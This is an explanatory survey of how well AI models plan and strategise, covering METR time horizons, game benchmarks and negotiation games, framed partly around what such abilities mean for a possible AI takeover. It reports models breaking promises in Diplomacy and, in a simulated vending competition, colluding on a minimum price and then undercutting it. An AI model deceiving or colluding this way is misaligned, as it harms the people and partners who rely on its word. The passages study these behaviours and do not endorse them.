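METR tries to choose tasks whose parts depend on one another. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. That takes planning in the ordinary sense, since the agent has to decide what to try next and drop approaches that aren't working.

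The same task also requires extensive knowledge and programming skill, and a single score cannot separate these from planning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Of these, adapting to mistakes is closest to planning. But an agent in a software task can usually run the program, see what went wrong and undo its last change, so a bad choice does little lasting harm.

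METR acknowledges most of this. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its original tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for value judgements. No other agents take part, few tasks involve a scarce resource, and very few penalize errors. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI could replace workers or threaten humanity. That goes too far, since a model that could not finish a one-hour repair would hardly be dangerous. A long horizon on these tasks is necessary for many dangerous plans, but it is far from sufficient because the tasks lack most of what makes planning strategic.

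The November edition added some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks involve research taste more than sequences of actions, but an agent with a long plan needs similar judgement when choosing which problem to work on.

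Results from real work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Yet the company's best model at the time had a horizon of about a week on METR's tasks. The kind of work made a large difference, with agents succeeding on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

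In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam takes such figures as proof that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading, and says that the gap is widening. The low success rate supports him better than the trend does, since doubling in seven months is not slow progress. The gap could also come from missing context rather than poor planning. METR gives people and agents the same self-contained instructions, while a researcher at OpenAI knows things about her project that nobody has written down for the agent.

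### Where long software work stalls

In an informal experiment, a researcher at METR (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recreate two card games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, as programs a person could play in a text terminal. This was much more to build than a typical METR task requires. The specifications were simplified, with one starting character or deck for each game. The harness ran the model in a loop and summarised the history whenever the context window was three-quarters full.

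The model produced mostly playable versions of both games. The researcher thinks he would have needed two to eight weeks to reach the same quality, yet METR puts the same model's time horizon at about 12 hours. The estimates differ partly because both games have detailed public guides, so the model had no design decisions to make, and partly because the researcher judged the result by playing it, with no strict pass mark.

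Fights in Slay the Spire mostly worked as they should. The map was the worst of the core parts, because a player could not tell which locations were connected. Many random events were missing, and some items did nothing. When the researcher asked for the complete games instead, the first attempt at Slay the Spire had obvious flaws in how a player progresses from one game to the next, and the first attempt at Balatro was unplayable because its interface was broken.

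The model used 26 million tokens on the simplified Slay the Spire and about 4.4 million on Balatro, out of 60 million allowed for each. It had plenty left, and seems to have stopped because it failed to notice how much was still wrong. A few hours of playing its own game might have revealed the problem with the map. In July the researcher examined the model's Slay the Spire more closely and found further faults, of a kind that only an experienced player or a long session would reveal. He remarks that models' work often looks good at first and worse on closer inspection. In a longer project, an agent with this weakness would build each new stage on earlier ones that it wrongly believed were finished.

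### Discovering the rules and the goal

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, but the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, gives agents none in its ARC-AGI-3 test. An agent enters a series of small interactive environments and has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

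On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness. The lower score comes from the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare every company's models. The higher score comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the context, the text that a model can see at one time. Astra was the same in both tests, so the software around it accounts for the gap. Most likely, Astra could work out the rules in most of the environments it failed, but lost some of what it had learned as the history grew. If so, much of its apparent difficulty with planning was due to a memory limit that engineers removed without training a better model.

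A model also depends on text it has just written. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without a chain of thought and put its 50% horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. This is a rough estimate, because the tasks differed from METR's and Astra solved nearly all of them. But it is far shorter than a working week, which suggests that even the best model does most of its work on long tasks by writing out its reasoning.

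### Learning a board game by playing it

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures whether a model gets better with practice. Earthborne Rangers is a board game in which a player explores a wilderness, builds a deck of cards and pursues missions over several in-game days. Epoch chose an obscure game so that models would be unlikely to know good strategies from their training. The agent plays the first five days of the campaign ten times and can keep notes between attempts. It can score up to 21 objectives, which it has to discover for itself, and only the better of its last two attempts counts.

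For comparison, Epoch recruited 15 people from the designers' networks, of whom 13 finished. They played through a text interface built on the same game engine for up to 60 hours each, and earned $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. The best of them achieved all 21 objectives. Early models scored well below an expert and hardly improved with practice. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the top players.

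Astra's first results were high partly because it discovered how to exploit one card, which let it avoid much of the trouble with fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card, but not to its full potential. The best human player had found the same strategy. Epoch then banned the card because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than the discovery of a single trick. The ban makes sense for that purpose, but the discovery is good evidence of strategic ability.

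Epoch measures learning separately by comparing a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two playthroughs and both count. In July 2026, the difference was zero or negative. By October, practice added five objectives to Claude Opus 5.5's score in one set-up, and two or three to the scores of other leading models.

An outside audit in July found that the earlier models had learned so little because they left contradictions in their notes and often filled them with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. A model that writes down a false rule and never revises it will keep planning around it, however carefully it thinks about each turn. Epoch also saw models try the same strategies repeatedly, and has since added a version in which up to four subagents can explore different ones.

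Keeping more history in context can help one model and hurt another. Epoch's harness compresses the history when it reaches a set length. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with compression at 250,000 tokens than with compression near the end of its context window, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. A test with one fixed setting could therefore have ranked the two models wrongly.

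### Slay the Spire and the value of many attempts

*Slay the Spire*, the game that Opus 4.6 rebuilt, has also become a test for players. A run takes hundreds of decisions about cards, fights and routes, and luck plays a large part. Junpei Komiyama, who helped develop an AI for the sequel, explains in AUTOMATON's interview about *Slay the Spire 2* (in Japanese) that a card chosen early may win the final battle, or may weaken the deck and lose the game long before then. A single result teaches a player little, because a good strategy can fail and a bad one can succeed.

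In Epoch AI's tests, language models won over 90% of Slay the Spire games at the easiest setting but at most 20% at the hardest. A player can make many poor choices and still win at the easiest setting, while the hardest requires preparing for dangers that are still far off.

Some of the difficulty again comes from memory. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes AgenticSTS, a harness that never shows the model its growing log. Before each decision, it assembles a short prompt from a few stores of information, such as the game's rules, summaries of earlier runs and tactical advice. At the lowest difficulty, where people win 16% of their games, the agent won three games out of ten without the optional stores and six out of ten with the library of tactical advice, a difference that could easily be luck. The agent also reached difficulty levels six to eight when it could carry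 lessons from one run to the next, compared with two to four otherwise.

Systems trained by reinforcement learning on the game itself do much better at the highest difficulty. Komiyama's team reports winning about 80% of games at that level in the sequel. GIGAZINE's report on the AI "Amber Eye" (in Japanese) describes a similar result for the original game, which one developer achieved on a home computer with a method modelled on AlphaZero. The program took about 460,000 games to win for the first time. After 13.8 million games, it was beating the highest difficulty, including the hidden final boss, 90% of the time. The developer had to reward partial progress as well as victory, because the program at first lost so consistently that it learned to rate every move as hopeless.

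## Chess, poker and StarCraft against specialised systems

The program that learned Slay the Spire over 13.8 million games had far more practice than any language model gets. Language models can also be compared with specialised programs in chess, poker and StarCraft, where people have spent decades improving those programs. Chess engines search, poker programs learn by playing against themselves, and the best StarCraft bots follow strategies that programmers wrote by hand. Each provides a standard of strong play that does not depend on which other language models took part. Players can see the whole board in chess, but they cannot see their opponents' cards in poker or most of the map in StarCraft, where both sides also act at once.

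### How well language models play chess

The website *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* rates models by their results in actual games, using engines of known strength to fix the scale. These are some of its ratings from November 2026, with each model at its best reasoning setting:

| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
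| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1072 | 882–1261 | 62 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 523 | 414–631 | 47 | 98.0% |
| Random moves | 400 | fixed | 2,003 | 100% |
| o1 | 148 | 33–262 | 83 | 92.9% |

The site estimates FIDE (international chess federation) ratings of about 2130 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 1760 for Astra. The first is the level of a strong club player, below the 2500 required to become a grandmaster.

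Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, put models and grandmasters on one scale. Each model played 32 games against eight engines. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, while the median grandmaster has 2730. The Elo formula converts such a gap into an expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

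Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated 529 Elo points below the median grandmaster, so it should score about 4.5 points in 100 games against that player.

The engines are much further ahead. Stockfish had a rating of 2085 when it could examine only 100 positions, and 2597 with 1,000. It therefore needs a few hundred positions to match Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it normally examines millions per second. At full strength it is rated 3,653 on the CCRL list, according to *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026), but that list ranks engines against each other, so the rating is not comparable with a human one.

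Ratings from different tests are not comparable either. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 1869 on a leaderboard that Doroshenko (2026) cites in *AI Benchmark Digest*, but only 1149 on ChessBench. Sol's rating of 2071 in the Princeton study is nearly 500 points above its rating on the Lichess-based site. Comparisons within one test are safer, and show fast progress. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested the best reasoning models of its time mostly against engine levels rated from 250 to 750.

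Reasoning accounts for much of this progress. On the Lichess-based site, GPT-5 is rated 1085 at its medium reasoning setting and 220 with no reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro rises from 623 at medium to 1963 at high. GPT-5.5 rises from 103 with no reasoning to 523 at its low setting, but does no better at its highest. But no reasoning model on the site surpassed GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model without reasoning training, until Gemini 3 Pro did in November 2025, and the older model still rates above GPT-5.6 Sol. It had presumably seen many written-out games in training and was good at continuing them, so its rating is poor evidence of general planning ability.

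### Illegal moves and bad moves

A model can lose at chess because it chooses bad moves or because it loses track of the position. The second problem was severe for older models. If its errors were independent, o1 would have a 5% chance of playing 40 moves without attempting an illegal one. The program that moves at random has won 73% of its games on the Lichess-based site. Random moves rarely produce a checkmate, so most of its opponents probably lost by making illegal moves.

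*ChessBench* (2026), an analysis that Claude wrote from the benchmark's published scores, argues that this is still the main failure and that weak play follows from it. Its best evidence is that giving one Claude Opus model a list of the legal moves raised its rate of legal moves from 8% to 73%. But the same scores count against the argument, because GPT-5.4 was the best at avoiding illegal moves and still had a lower rating than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose better moves.

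For the strongest models, bad moves are now a bigger problem than illegal ones. On the Lichess-based site, only 0.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's first attempts were illegal. Bhaskar and colleagues counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the player's expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points compared with Stockfish's choice. In 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini 3.1 Pro made a mistake 11% of the time, which would mean about four mistakes in a 40-move game.

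The models also had to predict how play would continue if both sides made good moves. Only 63% of Gemini's predicted lines were free of mistakes, so it often found a good move without correctly working out what would follow. This is a weakness in planning rather than in knowledge of the rules.

Bhaskar and colleagues also built a small language model, QUEEN, that gets its representation of the board from a chess network. They had it analyse the positions after its own candidate moves, then trained it on the combined analysis. After seven rounds of this, with Stockfish filtering out bad examples, its rating rose from 1782 to 2697. A language model can evidently play at about grandmaster level, but this one needed a specialised network and extensive chess training.

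### Why good poker must be unpredictable

A chess player loses nothing by playing the best move even if the opponent expects it, but a poker player whose bets are predictable reveals how strong her hand is.

Anna and Ben have put 2 chips in the pot. Anna draws a card that is equally likely to beat Ben's or lose to it, and only she knows which. She can bet 1 chip or check, in which case the better card wins the pot. If she bets, Ben can fold or call by paying 1 chip to see her card. She should always bet a winning card. Betting a losing card is a bluff, which wins 2 chips if Ben folds and loses 1 if he calls.

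If Anna never bluffs, Ben can fold whenever she bets, and her winning cards earn nothing extra. If she always bluffs, he can profit by always calling. Her best strategy is to bluff with a third of her losing cards. A quarter of her bets are then bluffs, and since Ben risks 1 chip to win 3, he does equally well by calling or folding. Ben should call two bets in three, for a similar reason. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Anna must also bluff at random, because Ben could exploit any pattern he noticed.

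Counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind most strong poker programs, finds such strategies by repeatedly playing against itself. After each round it calculates each action's regret, which is how much better or worse that action would have done than the player's current mixture of actions. It adds up each action's regrets across rounds, and in the next round it uses only actions with a positive total, in proportion to those totals.

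Suppose both players start at 50%. With a losing card, a bluff earns Anna 0.5 chips on average and a check earns 0, so her mixture earns 0.25. The regret is +0.25 for bluffing and −0.25 for checking. The method multiplies both by ½, the chance that she holds a losing card. (This weight is the "counterfactual" part. In a longer game it is the chance that the cards and the opponent's actions lead to this decision, assuming that the player herself tries to reach it.)

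| Round | Anna bluffs with a losing card | Ben calls | Anna's total regret afterwards: bluff | Anna's total regret afterwards: check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | +0.125 | +0.375 |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | | |

Anna alternates between bluffing too often and too rarely, but over many rounds her average approaches one in three and Ben's approaches two in three.

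Real poker needs much more computation. Such methods have essentially solved two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*). When players can choose their bet sizes, the game has more than 10¹⁶⁴ possible situations. Libratus, one of the first programs to beat top professionals at this version, used over 15 million core-hours.

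### Language models at the poker table

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had language models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates equilibrium play and learned through self-play over hundreds of millions of hands. They used a statistical method to remove most of the luck. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, added newer models and a set of expert rules. Results are in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets, per 100 hands:

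| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 |
| Slumbot, a 2018 champion program | −19.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 |
| Folding every hand | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |

GPT-4 would have done better by folding every hand. Three years later, GPT-5.5 lost to GTO Wizard AI by a smaller margin than Slumbot had in 2022, but Slumbot played an earlier version, and the difference is not much larger than the uncertainty. Li and colleagues' own figure for GPT-5.5 makes it hard to accept their claim that no language model can play well without guidance. How the models compare with people is less clear. Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, but they do so against other people, and Provost and colleagues had no professionals play their program.

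As in chess, some of the losses come from misreading the game state. GPT-5.3 got its own cards wrong in about 2% of hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. Claude Opus 4.6 once misread three fours as a worthless king and queen. Provost and colleagues think such errors explain only part of the gap.

The models' strategic weakness is that they play predictably. Before the shared cards appear, GPT-5.3 raises another player's bet only when it has one of the very best hands, so an alert opponent knows when to fold. The models seem to look for the best action with the cards they hold, without considering what they would do with other cards. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) similarly notes that a model can explain poker concepts fluently and still choose actions at the wrong frequencies. The model would still have to know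 how often to bluff even with a random-number generator, which would be easy to add to the harness.

The benchmark probably understates this weakness, because an opponent that adapted to GPT-5.3 could win more. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt, so it never learns to fold when GPT-5.3 raises.

Language models may do better against ordinary opponents than against an equilibrium program. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) compared language models with other programs in two simpler kinds of poker. A program based on regret minimisation beat every language model, but even GPT-4o, an old model without reasoning training, won chips from two of the three other learning programs it faced.

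The expert rules in *PokerSkill* cut the models' losses by 49–61%. A program identifies the situation, gives the model the relevant advice and restricts it to sensible actions. The experts who wrote the rules had spent years studying the recommendations of solvers, which are programs that compute equilibrium strategies. Much of the improvement therefore comes indirectly from solvers, although Li and colleagues describe the method as playing without training or solvers.

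Kaggle's Game Arena cannot show how far language models trail specialised programs, because its models play each other. Kelly (2026) announced in February, in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were leading its chess table. The same announcement opened a two-player poker contest among the top eight models. The winner of such a contest could still be far weaker than a specialised program.

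### One hour to write a StarCraft bot

StarCraft players build an economy, scout the map and fight with dozens of units in real time, which is far too fast for a model that thinks before each action. In StarSkirmish (McPheeters, 2026, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*), the model therefore writes a program to play for it. The model starts with the code of three demonstration bots, some standard libraries and a bot that can only gather minerals. It has one hour to write a better bot in C++, and can play practice games and read reports on them.

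GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score in October 2026, clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. But against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, Astra's bots won only 7% of their games. By the Elo formula, that win rate implies a gap of about 450 points, slightly smaller than the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the median grandmaster.

The one-hour limit makes the comparison unequal, because the programmers of the top three bots have worked on them for years. Nobody has measured what those programmers could write in an hour. In the notes to the first version of the test, *StarSkirmish Bench* (2026), McPheeters writes that the best models now benefit considerably from more than an hour, and he plans longer runs. The 7% is therefore a measure of what Astra can do quickly and provides little evidence about its limit.

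Other conditions make the test easier for the models than a human tournament would be. The models can practise against the same bots they will later face in the test, both sides always play the same faction, and there are only three maps, each for two players.

How the models spent the hour is more informative about their planning. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the strongest bots. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started these games early, while they were still losing them, and the weakest models rarely played them. Starting early looks like good strategic judgement, since a model can learn more from losing to Stardust than from beating a demonstration bot, but it could also be a side effect of faster programming. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about as well as Argon despite practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

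StarSkirmish also tests programming at least as much as strategy, and its scores correlate with those on olympiad programming problems. *From Winning to Understanding*, a 2026 benchmark based on the strategy game Red Alert, separates the two skills better because the models give high-level orders during 30-minute matches and ordinary software carries them out. None of the six models tested was best at everything. A model might run its economy well but coordinate its attacks badly, and poor scouting was common. GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake when it judged the café's opening hours only from sales during those hours. In both cases, the model acted without looking for the information it lacked.

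### What the gaps show about strategy outside games

The models rank very differently in chess and poker, as they did in the two business simulations. GPT-5.5's chess rating is only slightly above that of a player making random moves, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's is more than 1,600 points higher. At poker, GPT-5.5 loses less than half as much as Gemini. GPT-5.5 is also far worse at chess than its predecessor, GPT-5.2. A high or low rating in one game is therefore weak evidence about general strategic ability.

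The specialised systems also depend on conditions that are rare outside games. Because the rules are fixed, a poker program can play hundreds of millions of hands with modest computing power, and a StarCraft programmer can test a change in thousands of games. No one can replay an election or a trade war that often. A model competing in either would mostly face people and organisations that also lack this practice, so losing to Stockfish does not mean it would lose to them.

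The results suggest that training on a lot of writing about a contest is not enough to make a model plan well in it. Models have been trained on far more chess and poker theory than any player has read, yet the best of them play chess like a strong amateur. In poker, they misread cards and raise predictably. Similar errors could also do harm outside games, especially against an opponent who can run a copy of the same model to see what it is likely to do.

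A fairer test would use a newly invented game with hidden information and give people and models the same amount of practice before they play each other. Epoch AI's test with Earthborne Rangers comes close, but that game has no opposing player.

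## Games of alliance, negotiation and long campaigns

In many games, unlike chess, no player is strong enough to win alone. A player can do well by influencing others to do what she wants, or by choosing the right goals to pursue over the long run. A final score combines these two skills, but they matter separately for a takeover, which also requires a plan that persuasion alone cannot provide.

The board game Diplomacy calls for both skills. Seven players each command a European power on the eve of the First World War and try to capture supply centres, the regions that support armies and fleets. Before each move they talk, openly or in private, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises. They then write their orders in secret, which all take effect at once. Every unit is equally strong, so an attack on a defended region usually fails unless a second unit supports it, and that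 unit often belongs to another player.

### How Cicero divided the work

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a program that played the full game, conversation included, at a high human level. It kept the planning and the talking in separate parts, and a turn went roughly like this:

1. A planning module predicted from the board and the conversation what the other players would probably do.
2. The module searched for good orders in response. It also worked out which moves it wanted the player it was writing to to make. Meta called these planned moves "intents".
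3. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by today's standards, wrote messages to fit the intents.
4. As replies came in, the module revised its predictions and, if necessary, its orders.

If the module selected a fleet move to Portugal and an army move to Piedmont for France, the language model received those moves along with the conversation and wrote messages that fit them. *Large Language Models and Games* (2024) explains that the model learned to do this from transcripts of human games, to which Meta added the moves that the messages seemed to be based on.

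Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online Diplomacy league and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Newspapers credited it with a talent for negotiation and trickery. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested whether it had that talent. They had copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other, with three of the seven players able to send messages and the other four silent. The most useful kind of message gained a player an estimated 0.2 supply centres, which is indistinguishable from zero, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

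Copies of one program may gain little from exchanging messages, since they all plan in the same way, but two dozen games with people supported the same conclusion. Cicero won nearly all of them, even against top players, although people could reliably tell that it was a program and it deceived and persuaded less than they did. Its strength came from its planning module, a search program trained for this one game, so its success did not show whether a language model could do the planning itself.

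### General models without a planning module

Language models did badly in early tests of Diplomacy. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only o1, o1-preview and GPT-4o could win a minimal, single-player version within 20 game years. The smaller o1-mini could not take supply centres from other powers' units. Since o1-mini is a reasoning model and GPT-4o is not, reasoning training was neither necessary nor sufficient for winning.

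In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) enabled much smaller models to play complete games by describing the board better. For each unit, their harness gives the model the locations of the nearest enemies and free supply centres, along with every legal order. The model also keeps a private diary and a record of which players are friends or enemies. In the main test, the model played France in 20 games that ran until 1925, against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The score is the number of years a player survives plus the number of supply centres it holds, with a bonus for an early win, so a player that survives 25 years and holds 16 centres scores 41.

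| Model | Reasoning model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | yes | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | no | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| o4-mini | yes | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | no | 31.1 ± 1.1 |

Reasoning training makes almost no difference here, although it made a very large one on the planning competition's tasks. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between o3 and Kimi-K2 about 79% of the time.

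When Duffy and colleagues switched off negotiation, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from about 0.65 points to 3.1, a gap that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. This suggests that o3's advantage lay in choosing moves. It was also competent at diplomacy, since the other players stayed on unusually good terms with it even as its army grew. Duffy and colleagues suspect that these friendships held it back by making it reluctant to take territory from its allies.

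That explanation is plausible but poorly supported. By a rough calculation from the published p-values, the change in o3's lead is smaller than its standard error, so the friendships may have made no difference. The evidence that o3 chooses better moves than Kimi-K2 is stronger, but it comes from one pair of models that differ in many ways besides reasoning training. Both models also faced weak opponents and played the power that was easiest for Cicero. Tentatively, reasoning models plan moves better, but nobody has shown that they win by negotiating better. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so this conclusion may also be out of date.

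The weaker models struggled partly because they were passive. Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay where they were 58.9% of the time. The researchers rewrote the instructions in stages to put strong emphasis on attacking, and the share fell to 24.1%. With the final instructions, Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten instead of three. Needing to be told to attack is a strategic weakness, but a few lines of text greatly reduced it in these models.

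### Promises and price agreements

Players in Diplomacy lie, and so do models, or at least they often fail to do what they said they would. Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out the promises that four models made over eight games each, and compare them with the next set of orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises, the lowest share, and Kimi-K2 broke 51%, the highest. The kind of promise mattered more than the model:

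| What the model promised | Share of promises broken, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|
| To stay out of the way | 10–30% |
| Not to attack, or to help defend | 19–49% |
| To join an attack | 60–78% |
| To support another player's unit | 66–76% |

Duffy and colleagues think that the models understand which promises would be disadvantageous to keep and break those, but some broken promises could instead be mistakes. Keeping a promise of support requires a correctly written support order, which these models often get wrong, while a model can keep a promise to stay out of the way by doing nothing. The check counted any failure to act as a broken promise, whatever the reason. But only 6–14% of all orders were invalid, so mistakes probably explain a minority of the broken promises. The rest could be deception or a change of plan after the conversation ended.

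Newer models break agreements too. In July 2026 Andon Labs ran its competitive vending test with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each model ran a vending machine near the others on a busy San Francisco street for a simulated year, and they could email one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. These counts do not show which model was least trustworthy, because a model that made more agreements had more to break.

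Opus 5 also finished with the most money, although reports differ on how much. With only three players and nothing to compare the result with, nobody can tell whether cheating helped.

Seeing the short-term gain from breaking a price agreement takes little foresight. While the others keep to the agreed minimum, whoever sells for slightly less gets most of the customers, and the loss of trust comes later. It is much harder to judge whether a year of keeping agreements would earn more than a year of price-cutting. Opus 5's attempt to become a wholesaler is better evidence of long-run thinking, because a wholesaler can profit from other sellers' sales as well as its own.

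*CoffeeBench* tests similar skills in a simulated coffee trade, where the model plays a roaster that buys from farmers and sells to retailers over several months. Stronger models sought deals, while weaker ones mostly waited for others to approach them. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote coherent reasoning about its business for long stretches without acting, and it earned little. Inaction hurt its results more than bad decisions did, as it had for Mistral-Small, which left its armies in place.

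Games of hidden identity depend even more on conversation. *Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on Werewolf, a party game in which a few players secretly try to eliminate the others, who vote on whom to expel. In that work, language models anticipated the other players better when they planned before speaking, but complicated prompts could make their conversation less coherent.

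### Choosing a course in Civilization V

*Vox Deorum*, by John Chen's group (not the CEO-Bench team), mainly studies a much longer game without conversation, from the Civilization series of computer games. Each player leads a people from antiquity to the space age, founding cities, researching technologies, trading and fighting. Players can win by conquest, science, culture or diplomacy, among other ways, so they also have to decide which kind of victory to pursue.

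The Vox Deorum system reverses Cicero's division of labour by having a language model choose the strategy and conventional game software carry it out. On each turn the model receives a written report on the game. It can then change the kind of victory it pursues, the next technology and policy, its economic and military priorities and its general attitude towards rivals. The software moves the units, fights the battles and runs the cities. The model cannot declare war or propose a treaty itself, so the test measures how well it chooses a strategy, and its ability to influence other players has very little effect on the result.

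Chen and colleagues ran 2,327 complete four-player games. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, set one player's strategy in 983 of them, and the Chinese model GLM-4.6 did so in 425. In the other 919, the game's built-in AI set that player's strategy, for comparison. All the opponents used the built-in AI. The models had a simple prompt and a memory of only their last decision and the reason for it.

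GPT-OSS-120B's win rate was 2.65 percentage points lower than the built-in AI's, and GLM-4.6's was 1.61 points lower, but both differences could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, GPT-OSS-120B's true win rate could be anywhere from 6.5 points lower to about one point higher. The civilisation a player happened to get mattered far more, since playing as Songhai raised the win rate by about 32 points.

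The models played differently, though. GPT-OSS-120B preferred conquest and won that way much more often. Both models changed strategy less often than the built-in AI, and Chen and colleagues call them stubborn. When they were losing, the models sometimes switched to a strategy meant for finishing off a beaten enemy, which hastened their defeat. They also wasted resources on wars with enemies too far away to matter.

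A tie with the built-in AI could mean that the models choose strategy as well as the built-in rules do, or that strategy hardly matters once good software handles the details. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the built-in AI with a player that picks technologies and policies at random and leaves nearly every other strategic setting at its default. This player has 1339 points on a scale where the built-in AI has 1500. By the Elo formula, it would finish ahead of the built-in AI in only about 28% of pairings, so strategy does matter.

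### Estimating who is winning

CivBench ran 307 eight-player games with seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The final result of a game lasting several hundred turns provides little information about the seven players who lost. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to estimate, on every turn, each player's chance of winning the game, using 23 measures such as the player's share of the cities and how far it trails in technology. They tested the network on games it had not trained on. They then averaged each player's estimated chances over the game, weighting later turns more heavily, compared each average with the strongest player's, and converted these standings into ratings.

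The estimates predicted winners better than the game's own score did, especially for victories other than conquest. But in 146 of the 551 games used for the ratings and training, the eventual winner did not have the best average estimate. The researchers corrected for this by placing the winner first, and the overall order of the players was almost the same without the correction. However, sudden victories are common in this game, and a measure based on who is usually ahead gives little weight to planning or anticipating one.

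Four combinations of model and set-up performed about as well as the built-in AI, with ratings from 1491 to 1503, and none was consistently better. These were not the strongest models of 2026, and the built-in AI is not especially good at strategy. Games of this kind usually have to give their AI players large bonuses to match good human players. But the built-in AI contains more than ten years of work by people who know the game well, while the models had a short prompt.

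The set-up mattered as much as the model. In one version, a weaker model read the detailed reports and wrote briefings for the strategist, which raised Kimi-K2.5's rating by 67 points and lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 99. Sonnet 4.5 pursued a scientific victory for 65% of the game without briefings and 78% with them. Its two versions played in the same games and usually pursued the same kind of victory, which reduced each other's chances, so a strategist that paid more attention to its rivals would have considered another route.

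Most of the models changed the kind of victory they were pursuing between two and six times a game, usually when their estimated chance of winning was well below one in eight, which is an equal share among eight players. Chen and colleagues call this pattern mainly reactive. It may be, but in a game with a clear leader most players are below one in eight most of the time, so even random changes would tend to look reactive. The built-in AI changed its target about 20 times a game and did no better than the best models, so frequent changes are not a sign of skill.

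### A missed threat in Civilization VI

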